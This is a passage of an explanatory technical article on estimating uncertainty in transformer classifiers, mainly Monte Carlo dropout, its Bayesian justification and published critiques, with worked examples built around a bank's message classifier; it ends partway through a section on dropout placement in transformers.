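# Monte Carlo dropout and built-in uncertainty in transformers

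## What are the two approaches, and what should an uncertainty estimate do?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models and many image models. When used as a classifier, it assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. The largest of these probabilities is often a poor measure of the model's confidence, so researchers have looked for better measures in two broad ways.

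One approach leaves the trained transformer as it is. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), the best-known method of this kind, runs the network several times with random units switched off and uses the spread of its outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The other approach, built-in uncertainty, changes the network's layers or training so that it produces an uncertainty estimate along with the answer.

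### From a sentence to a probability

Suppose a bank has trained a transformer to sort customers' messages into three intents: lost card, failed payment and balance enquiry. A customer writes "I lost my card last night." A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table converts each token into a vector of several hundred numbers. The model adds information about word order, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often a dozen or more. In each layer, an attention step mixes into every token's vector a weighted average of information from the other tokens, with more weight on those that match it well. The vector for "lost" can then include information from "card". A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

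After the last layer the classifier keeps one vector as a summary of the whole sentence. Call this hidden vector h. The output layer computes z = Wh + b, where W and b are learned numbers, and so produces one score (a logit) per label. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the classifier answers "lost card".

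At each training step, dropout sets a new random fraction of the hidden units to zero, say one in ten, and scales up the rest to keep the average signal the same. Since any unit may be missing, the network tends to learn features that don't depend on particular other units, and it overfits less. MC dropout keeps dropout on at test time. Engineers normally switch it off then, because they want the same message to get the same answer every time and because the full network already behaves roughly like an average of all the thinned networks sampled in training.

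### Why a high probability can mean very little

Softmax only compares the logits with one another. The probabilities must add up to one, so if someone sends the bank a line of football commentary, the classifier will divide all its probability among lost cards, failed payments and balance enquiries. The formula doesn't measure whether the hidden vector is near any that the training messages produced. The output layer divides the hidden space into one region per label, and a label's probability rises as the vector moves deeper into its region. Training messages fill only part of each region, but a vector deep in the empty part of the "lost card" region still gets a probability close to one for that label.

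Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks of linear layers joined by the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces, and within each piece the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. As an input x is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a piece that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit for almost any x, as long as no two rows of V are identical, so the top probability tends to one. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not prevent this, because the gap still grows without limit. The softmax is not the only cause of this high confidence, because Hein and colleagues also proved that in networks whose units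 respond to distance from the training points, the probability of each of the K labels approaches 1/K far from the data.

The proof does not carry over to transformers. Attention is not piecewise linear, normalisation inside the layers keeps the vectors from growing indefinitely, and text comes from a finite vocabulary. (The theorem does not strictly apply to images either, because their pixel values are bounded, as the paper notes.) The weaker point about the output layer does carry over, and it is enough to make a transformer's softmax probability suspect on strange inputs.

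### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

A model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The message "My money isn't there" might be about a failed payment or a balance enquiry, and two careful annotators could label it differently however many such messages the bank collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The message "cc gone pls block" is clear, but if the bank's training data contain almost no text-speak, whether the classifier gets it right depends on accidents of training. A few hundred labelled examples would resolve the uncertainty.

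A deep ensemble gives a way to tell them apart. It consists of several networks, trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions one averages and whose disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Say an ensemble has two members and two labels. If both members answer (0.5, 0.5), they agree that the case is a toss-up. If one answers (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), but each member is certain and they contradict each other. The usual bookkeeping relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

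entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy measures the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the mutual information measures the epistemic part. Both ensembles have a total uncertainty of one bit, which is all aleatoric when the members agree and all epistemic when they disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), describes deep ensembles as the usual standard of comparison. However, an ensemble commonly has five networks, which need five times as much storage as one network and five times as much computation to train and run.

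Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either depending on the model and its inputs. For example, "My money isn't there" may stop being ambiguous if the bank's classifier also receives the customer's account history. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and treats the whole scheme as contradictory. *Position* (2025) points out that, in practice, the aleatoric estimate overstates the real noise when a model is systematically wrong because it is too simple for the task.

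More data can remove epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the right place, a condition that textbooks often omit when they define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example. Someone tosses a hidden coin once, and every label in region 1 equals the result. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin. The label in region 1 has one bit of uncertainty, which is epistemic on the standard measure. A million more observations from region 0 would not reduce it, but a single observation from region 1 would remove it. Likewise, ten thousand more bank messages will not teach the classifier anything about football. Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can shrink to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive,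 which is a reason to treat even the standard of comparison as an estimate.

Football commentary is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. It is far OOD because it looks nothing like a message to a bank. "Can I add my sister to my account?" is near OOD because it comes from the same customers and uses much the same vocabulary, but none of the three labels fits. Near inputs are usually harder to catch, since their hidden vectors can land among familiar ones. Researchers also test a milder change, in which the input looks different but a correct label still exists, such as a lost-card message full of typing errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) examined both this milder shift and wholly foreign data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* Ideally, uncertainty would grow steadily as inputs move away from the training data,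 a property called distance awareness.

### When a method steps in

"Post-hoc" and "built-in" are the ends of a range, and the useful question is when the method intervenes.

A method applied after training leaves the weights fixed and can only work with what the network computes. It can rescale the logits or measure how far a hidden vector lies from the hidden vectors of the training data. MC dropout is also applied after training, but its usual justification assumes that the network was trained with dropout.

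During fine-tuning, the further training that fits a pretrained transformer to a particular task, one can also add a second output for confidence, or show the network foreign data and penalise high probabilities on it. At the far end of the range, the designer alters the layers themselves. For example, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on how close an input is to the training points. The categories overlap, since one can also make SNGP's changes to a pretrained transformer during fine-tuning. Deep ensembles do not fit the range well because they need several training runs but no new kind of layer.

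Where a method falls on this range largely determines who can use it. Anyone with access to a model's logits can rescale them, but only someone able to train the model can redesign its attention.

Saying that a model has "an internal representation of uncertainty" can mean different things. One is that the hidden space preserves distance, so an input unlike the training data ends up far from the training data's hidden vectors. SNGP aims for this. Another is that some hidden quantities, such as weights, attention scores or logits, are random variables. Each has a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the spread carries through to the output. This spread doesn't necessarily grow with distance from the training data.

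Or they may mean that part of the network has learned to output an uncertainty score. Evidential networks do this by predicting the parameters of a distribution over probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg report that these networks tend to be overconfident on far OOD inputs without foreign examples in training or a model of how densely the data fill the hidden space. The problem may lie in the training loss, since Young cites a 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss on ordinary labels does not push a network towards faithful estimates of how uncertain its own probabilities are. SNGP combines several of these ideas, since its Gaussian process also makes the logits random.

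### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) put it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the predictions:

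ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Suppose the bank's classifier handles 200 messages. On 150 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 120 right, an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 28 right, an accuracy of 0.56 and a gap of 0.04. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.085, or 8.5%.

Temperature scaling, the standard repair, divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The labels keep their order, so accuracy does not change. The chosen T minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, on held-out labelled data. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is an easy problem with a single best answer as long as the model makes at least one mistake on that data. If it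 makes none, the fit drives T towards zero and the top probability towards 1, which is a bad outcome if the held-out set was just too small to include a mistake.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of one image classifier with 100 labels from 16.5% to 1.3%. Newer networks are often better calibrated before scaling, but temperature scaling remains a common baseline, for instance in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

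A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. If 40% of all messages concern lost cards, a classifier that answers "lost card" with a confidence of 0.4 every time has an ECE of about zero. Careful studies therefore add a measure such as the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, which penalises vagueness as well as miscalibration.

The usual measure of OOD detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar bank messages score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD foreign texts score 0.5 and 0.9. The text at 0.9 scores higher than all three messages and the text at 0.5 scores higher than two, which is five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

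In selective prediction, the system answers when the uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Suppose the classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 messages, but only 32 of them fall among the 800 messages it is least uncertain about. Answering only those 800 cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against the share of cases answered as the threshold varies.

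### Good calibration, no warning

A classifier can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose the bank's classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on every bank message and is right nine times in ten, so its ECE is zero. If it also has a confidence of 0.9 on every line of football commentary, then every pair of a bank message and a football line is a tie, the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence score is useless for telling the two apart. Measuring ECE on bank messages would not reveal this, and ECE is undefined on the football lines because they have no correct label.

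Temperature scaling won't reliably fix this either. With two labels, it cannot change the AUROC of the confidence score, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same T leaves the inputs in the same order. With more labels the order can change, but T is not fitted to improve it.

Ovadia and colleagues found the same gap in convolutional image networks, an older design than the transformer. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, then tested them on rotated digits, shifted digits and letters. Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated predictions on ordinary test digits, but as the distortion grew, nearly every other method except the untreated network had a better Brier score. Most methods gave confident answers on the letters. On photographs distorted with 80 combinations of type and strength, the ECE of temperature scaling was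 low for mild distortion and rose sharply with severity, while ensembles and MC dropout tended to do better.

Entropy can flag unfamiliar inputs only if it is higher on them than on familiar ones. When a network trained on animals and vehicles was given photographs of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. But a temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar photographs, so this result alone doesn't show that temperature scaling is better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

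## How does Monte Carlo dropout work, and is it Bayesian?

Temperature scaling adjusts the output of a single run of the network. MC dropout compares the outputs of many.

### The algorithm

Take a classifier that engineers have trained with a dropout rate of p, say 0.1. To estimate how uncertain it is about one message:

1. Leave the weights as they are and switch dropout on.
2. Draw a random mask with one entry for each hidden unit that dropout can remove. Each entry is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise.
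3. Run the message through the network, multiplying each unit's output by its entry in the mask. This gives one set of label probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh mask each time, for T passes in all.
5. Average the T sets of probabilities and measure how much they vary.

The factor 1/(1 − p) gives every entry an average of one. Engineers call this version inverted dropout. The original 2012 version has the same effect. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, 2019) describes how it left the surviving units' outputs unscaled during training, then multiplied every unit's output by 1 − p after training.

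Write P_t(k) for the probability that pass t gives to label k, and H for entropy in bits. Then:

mean prediction: M(k) = (1/T) Σ_t P_t(k)

entropy of the mean: H(M) = −Σ_k M(k) log₂ M(k)

variance for label k: V(k) = (1/T) Σ_t (P_t(k) − M(k))²

mutual information: I = H(M) − (1/T) Σ_t H(P_t)

The classifier chooses the label with the highest mean probability. The entropy of the mean probabilities measures total uncertainty, and the variance measures how much one label's probability varies between passes. The mutual information is calculated as for a deep ensemble, with passes in place of separately trained networks. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. For networks that predict a number instead of a label, they take the variance of the T outputs and add a constant, 1/τ, for the noise in the data.

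The number of passes needed depends on how much the predictions vary from pass to pass. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. If a label's probability has a standard deviation of 0.4 across passes, the standard error of its mean is about 0.13 after ten passes and 0.04 after 100. The passes can run in parallel, so the user need not wait longer, but T passes still take T times the computation of an ordinary prediction. According to Joachim Sicking's chapter section in the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a common way to reduce the computation is to apply dropout only at the last layer. The network can then compute everything before that layer once and repeat only the final step, which takes little computation.

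### Two messages with the same average

Suppose the bank's classifier has only two labels, failed payment and balance enquiry. On "My money isn't there", every pass gives 50/50. On a message in heavy text-speak, half the passes give 90/10 and half give 10/90. The mean prediction for both messages is 50/50, which has an entropy of one bit.

A 90/10 prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and so does a 10/90 prediction. Subtracting the average entropy of the passes from the entropy of the mean separates the two messages:

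| | "My money isn't there" | Text-speak message |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the passes | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Variance of either label's probability | 0 | 0.16 |

This distinction lets the bank decide whether to ask a customer for clarification or label more messages of the same kind. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used a similar split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to find the data points most worth labelling, though with a more elaborate Bayesian neural network than MC dropout.

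However, the arithmetic shows only that removing units changes the answer to one message and not to the other. Calling the 0.53 bits epistemic uncertainty requires some reason to think that the randomly thinned networks represent the different networks consistent with the training data. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian argument was meant to provide that reason.

### Dropout training as variational inference

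In Bayesian statistics, one doesn't look for the single best set of weights. One starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights ω, and updates it on the training data to get the posterior:

posterior(ω) ∝ likelihood(labels given inputs and ω) × prior(ω)

Training shifts probability toward weights that explain the labels well. The prediction is then the average of all possible networks' predictions, each weighted by that network's posterior probability. The networks that still have appreciable probability agree on inputs where the training data determine the answer, but they can disagree on other inputs. This disagreement is called epistemic uncertainty.

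Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, chosen from a family that is easy to sample from. The aim is to find the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical. The posterior is unknown, but minimising that divergence is equivalent to minimising a quantity that one can estimate:

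−Σ_n E_q[log likelihood(y_n given x_n and ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the N training examples, and the other is small when q stays close to the prior.

In Gal and Ghahramani's family, each distribution q is defined by a learned matrix M for each layer. Sampling from q sets each column of M to zero with probability p and leaves the other columns unchanged. Setting a column to zero has the same effect as dropping the unit that feeds into it, so sampling weights from q is equivalent to sampling a dropout mask.

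Now put this family into the objective. To estimate the first term, draw one mask for each training example and compute the loss of the thinned network. That is what dropout training already does. For the KL term, Gal and Ghahramani derive an approximation proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and many engineers already add such a penalty, called weight decay, to stop weights from growing too large. After one divides everything by N and τ, the variational objective matches the ordinary dropout loss if the strength of the weight decay is

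λ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nτ)

Here l sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero, and τ is 1 for classification. On this account, training a network with dropout and suitable weight decay is already approximate Bayesian inference. Each pass at test time uses weights drawn from q, and the average of the outputs approximates the Bayesian prediction.

### What the derivation needs

Gal and Ghahramani describe the result as a mathematical equivalence to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each feeds into the next. The approximation involves several steps, some more important than others.

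The derivation turns a Gaussian process into a network by replacing the process's covariance function, which specifies how similar the outputs for two inputs should be, with an average over K random terms, one for each hidden unit. In effect, the exact model becomes a finite network with a Gaussian prior on its weights. The derivation also assumes dropout before every weight layer. Training can use one dropout mask per example because the resulting estimate is noisy but correct on average.

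The KL term causes more trouble, because a dropout mask allows each column only two values, zero and its learned value, and the KL divergence between such a distribution and a smooth Gaussian prior is infinite. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each of the two points with an extremely narrow Gaussian, with a standard deviation of around 10⁻³³, which a computer would round to zero. This leaves a very large constant in the objective, which they ignore because it doesn't affect training. However, as Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, the resulting objective isn't strictly the bound that variational inference requires. The approximation also relies on a large number of hidden units.

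The formula for the weight decay λ contains the dataset size N, so with a fixed prior, λ has to fall as the dataset grows. Gal (2016) calls this requirement the "KL condition" in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. An engineer who doubles the dataset and keeps the old weight decay has in effect changed the prior or the assumed noise. Engineers usually choose dropout and weight decay for accuracy, so a pretrained transformer may not satisfy the condition.

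Even if every step of the argument held exactly, variational inference would only find the family's best approximation to the true posterior, which could still be poor if nothing in the family is close to it. The argument justifies calling the procedure Bayesian, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are close to the true posterior's.

### The first experiments

Gal and Ghahramani's own tests were encouraging. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then used them to predict values well beyond the end of the data. The network confidently predicted a value that made no sense when dropout was off. With MC dropout, the prediction was still wrong, but the spread was much wider.

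The spread kept growing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units but levelled off in networks with tanh units. The researchers attribute this to the different Gaussian processes that the two types of unit approximate. A simpler explanation is that removing a unit changes the answer more when its output is large, and far from the data ReLU outputs can keep growing while tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1.

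They also rotated a handwritten 1 in steps and ran 100 passes on each of the 12 resulting images. The classifier read the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the rest as a 7. For the images in the middle, the probability of the leading label varied widely between passes. An ordinary softmax output can hide this variation, because a single pass may give a high probability.

Gal and Ghahramani's largest comparison used ten standard regression datasets, and MC dropout had a better log-likelihood than two earlier Bayesian methods on all ten. Log-likelihood is higher when a method gives higher probability to the correct values. This result is weak evidence about the spread, because the score also depends on accuracy and on the noise setting τ, which they tuned separately for each dataset. They also used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005 on networks with 50 hidden units, so at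 the lower rate each pass drops an average of 0.25 hidden units.

On the Boston housing data, MC dropout scored −2.46, against −2.57 for probabilistic backpropagation and −2.90 for an older variational method. When Gal and Ghahramani set the dropout rate to zero, so that every pass gave the same prediction, the score was −2.59. So most of the advantage over the older method didn't come from variation between passes.

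### A spread that does not shrink

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate. In 2016 the reinforcement learning researcher Ian Osband objected that the spread from dropout at a fixed rate does not necessarily shrink. The problem appears in a model with a single weight w.

Suppose the input is always 1, so the model's output is just w, and the labels are noisy measurements of some number. With inverted dropout the output is mw, where m is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of m is 1. The mean of m² is (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/(1 − p). The variance of m is therefore 1/(1 − p) − 1 = p/(1 − p), and the variance of the output is

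w² p / (1 − p)

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula for the spread, and it does not affect the spread indirectly by changing w. Averaged over masks, the squared error on a label y is (y − w)² + w²p/(1 − p). The second term penalises spread, but like the first, it appears once for every example. Doubling the data therefore doubles both terms, and the best w is still (1 − p) times the average label.

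If the labels average 2 and p is 0.1, training settles on w = 1.8. The dropout variance is then 1.8² × 0.1/0.9 = 0.36, and the standard deviation is 0.6. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is nearly flat, the exact posterior for the weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000, while the dropout standard deviation is 0.6 in both cases.

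Under the KL condition, the spread gets slightly wider as N grows, because weight decay pulls w slightly below 1.8 and reducing the decay lets w rise back towards 1.8. A wider layer reduces the spread. If 1,000 identical units contribute equally to the output and dropout removes them independently, the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. But the spread then depends on the size of the layer and not on the amount of data.

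Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) returned to the problem in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to Foong and colleagues' summary, duplicating the dataset does not change MC dropout's predictions, and in linear models the uncertainty does not fall as the dataset grows, provided the dropout rate and weight decay stay fixed. In a Bayesian model, a second set of independent observations that happened to match the first would count as new evidence and narrow the posterior.

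Something similar may have happened in one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments. They trained a simulated agent to collect rewards and used a single dropout pass to choose each action, so that uncertainty made it explore. It passed an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent with the usual exploration rule needed 175. But the dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to its continued random moves. A spread that doesn't shrink with experience would produce this pattern.

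### What dropout cannot express

While the single-weight example concerns the amount of spread, Foong and colleagues studied how the spread varies across inputs. If the training data form two separate clusters, the uncertainty should be low at both clusters and higher between them. They proved that MC dropout cannot produce this pattern in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, as long as dropout doesn't also remove inputs.

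The proof is short. Let h_i(x) be the output of hidden unit i and w_i the weight that connects it to the final output. The masks are independent, so the variances from the single-weight example add up:

variance(x) = (p / (1 − p)) Σ_i w_i² h_i(x)²

Each h_i is a straight-line function of the input with its negative part set to zero. Its square is flat at zero and then curves upwards as a parabola. This square is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so the variance anywhere between the two clusters can't exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 between them.

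The result holds for every member of the family, so better training, a different prior or a different dropout rate cannot fix the problem. The exact posterior does not have this limitation because its weights are correlated, which lets errors in different weights cancel at the training points but not elsewhere. Independent masks prevent such cancellation. Foong and colleagues checked this on two clusters of points in a plane. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior, gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them, whereas MC dropout was equally confident in both places.

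Modern networks have many layers, so the theoretical limit doesn't apply to them. Foong and colleagues also proved that, at any dropout rate between 0 and 1, a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired over a bounded region. This result doesn't hold if dropout also removes inputs.

But training may not find such a network. When they trained deeper networks on the same two clusters, MC dropout's standard deviation between the clusters was often about a tenth of the reference value from a Gaussian process, and adding layers didn't help. In another test, they started from variational distributions that already had the right increase in uncertainty between the clusters, and further training removed it. They concluded that the training objective was at least part of the cause.

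To see whether this matters in practice, Foong and colleagues let each method choose its own training data from 11,934 records on ship propulsion. Each began with five labelled records and then asked 50 times for the label of the record it was most uncertain about. A useful uncertainty estimate should beat random choice. The figures are errors on held-out records, where lower is better:

| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | MC dropout, chosen | MC dropout, random |
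|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing records by MC dropout was three times worse than choosing them at random. With more layers it made little difference, apart from a gain of about 10% with three. Foong and colleagues found that MC dropout's uncertainty estimates stayed high for clusters from which it had already taken many records, so it kept choosing from them. This explains the poor result more than the convexity theorem does, and it is much closer to Osband's objection.

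These are small problems with few input dimensions, where "between the training points" has a clear meaning. Foong and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which they could approximate the exact answer. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) takes a more hopeful view of the theorem about depth and shows deep networks that become more uncertain between clusters, though less fully than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. But those networks use independent Gaussian distributions over the weights, not dropout, so they support MC dropout only indirectly.

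### A recent comparison with two Bayesian models

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) ran a simpler version of the test in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They generated data from a sine wave plus a quadratic, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, and left out the training points between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted three models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network sampled by a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and a network with MC dropout. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

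The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The MC dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near them. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout interval widened but was still about equally wide everywhere. Adding Gal and Ghahramani's noise term, 1/τ, wouldn't change this, because it is the same for every input.

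A two-dimensional version with a hole in the data gave the same result. The dropout network's predictions were badly wrong inside the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. Djupskås and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500 so that both would fit the training region about equally well.

According to Foong and colleagues' theorem, the dropout family with two hidden layers could have produced an interval that widens in the gap. The interval stayed flat, so this is another case in which training didn't find a solution that exists.

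Retraining from a different random starting point changed the predicted curve but not the flat shape of the interval. But when Djupskås and colleagues pooled predictions from several starting points, the uncertainty widened in the gap and beyond the data, much as it did for the Bayesian models. The separately trained networks agreed near the data and diverged elsewhere. The pooled interval came even closer to the Bayesian shape when the researchers trained the networks without dropout. The useful disagreement in this experiment therefore came from training several networks rather than from the dropout masks.

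The experiment is limited to small networks, artificial curves and a single dropout rate. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before rejecting the method outright. The abstract of *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* first stated that MC dropout's estimates are less reliable than those of traditional Bayesian methods, but the version published in 2026 states only that they may be.

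The results also seem to conflict with the carbon dioxide experiment, in which the spread widened outside the data. The variance formula suggests how both could be right. The variance depends on the size of the hidden outputs, weighted by their influence on the answer, and the formula has no term for distance from the training data. Those outputs grow with distance from the data in only some networks.

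### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Defenders of MC dropout can reply that the dropout rate p should not be fixed. The variance of a single weight is proportional to p/(1 − p), so lowering p as the data accumulate shrinks the spread. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (Verdoja and Kyrki, 2020) points out that the quality of the estimates depends on settings that the user has to calibrate. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes much of the method's poorer calibration compared with ensembles to the dropout rate, and recommends searching for a good value. The simplest way to find one is to train at several rates and keep the one with the best log-likelihood on held-out data.

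In Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, however, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 started with different amounts of spread but ended training with almost the same amount. So the weights can partly adapt to the dropout rate, at least in layers of 1,024 units.

A more principled option is to learn the dropout rate p along with the weights. A mask of zeros and ones changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't compute how a small change in p would affect the loss. Concrete dropout (2017) replaces each zero or one with a random number that is usually very close to zero or one but changes smoothly with p. Variational dropout (2015) uses Gaussian noise instead of zeros, and Labach and colleagues note that it can learn a rate for the whole network, for each layer or for each unit.

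Learning the dropout rate answers Osband's objection in its original form. The misfit that the masks cause adds up over all N examples, while the part of the KL term that rewards random masks does not grow with N. As N grows, the misfit therefore dominates and the learned rate falls.

However, the spread may not shrink at the right speed. In the single-weight example, dropout allows the weight only two values, zero and one other number. Ten measurements that average 2 make zero very implausible, so the learned dropout rate falls almost to zero and the spread becomes far narrower than the exact posterior. A wide layer has many more possible masks, so it may not behave this badly. The convexity theorem still applies when the rate is learned, and in deeper networks learning the rate doesn't guarantee that training will put the uncertainty in the right places.

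### MC dropout as a cheap ensemble

MC dropout can also be defended without the Bayesian claim, as a way of averaging over many networks, an idea as old as dropout itself. A layer with N units has 2^N possible masks, and each mask defines a thinned network. Labach and colleagues report that for a network with a single hidden layer, a softmax output and a dropout rate of one half, switching dropout off is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2^N thinned networks. MC dropout samples some of these networks and takes the ordinary average of their predictions, which also lets one see how much they disagree.

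On this view, the disagreement is useful if it predicts errors or reveals unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the masks approximate a posterior, and researchers can test that usefulness directly. Some evidence supports this view, such as Ovadia and colleagues' finding that MC dropout tended to stay better calibrated than temperature scaling on heavily distorted photographs.

The thinned networks share all their weights, which weakens this defence. They come from the same training run, so they tend to make the same mistakes, while separately trained networks can reach different solutions. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* lists this lack of diversity among the drawbacks of MC dropout compared with deep ensembles, and Djupskås and colleagues' pooled networks illustrate it. MC dropout also avoids training and storing extra networks, but 20 passes through one network take four times as much computation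 as one pass through each of five networks of the same size.

*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) converts the passes into a single uncertainty score. It takes the mean m and variance v of the winning label's probability, computes S = m(1 − m)/v − 1, and divides the number of labels by the absolute value of S. For the text-speak message, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so S is about 0.56 and the uncertainty is about 3.6. For "My money isn't there", v is zero, so S is infinite and the uncertainty is zero. Like mutual information, the score does not measure ambiguity on which all the passes agree.

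Hoblos and colleagues call the method fully Bayesian, but the calculation needs only the mean and variance, so it would work just as well for a plain ensemble. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits and found a median score of 0.33 on ordinary test digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing, which are far OOD. On very noisy digits, accuracy fell from 99.25% to 9.74%, about chance level, yet the median score rose only to 0.53. They compared the method with two evidential networks but not with the ordinary variance or mutual information of the same passes, so the results do not show whether the new formula improves on those measures.

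## What happens when dropout is switched on in a pretrained transformer?

Most of the MC dropout experiments described so far used small networks in which every hidden unit does the same kind of job. A transformer has several kinds of parts, and the effect of a dropout mask depends on which part it is applied to and on whether the network was trained with dropout. Most recent large language models were not trained with it.

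### Where the masks go

Each transformer layer has two sub-layers, the attention step and the feed-forward network. A residual connection adds each sub-layer's output to its input, so the sub-layer corrects a token's vector instead of replacing it. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists the usual places for dropout: the input embeddings (the token vectors from the lookup table), the attention weights after their softmax, and the output of each sub-layer before the residual connection adds it to the input. Classifiers commonly apply one more dropout mask to the summary vector h, before the output layer.

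Dropout on the embeddings sets some of the numbers that represent each token to zero, and the lost information affects the computation in every later layer.

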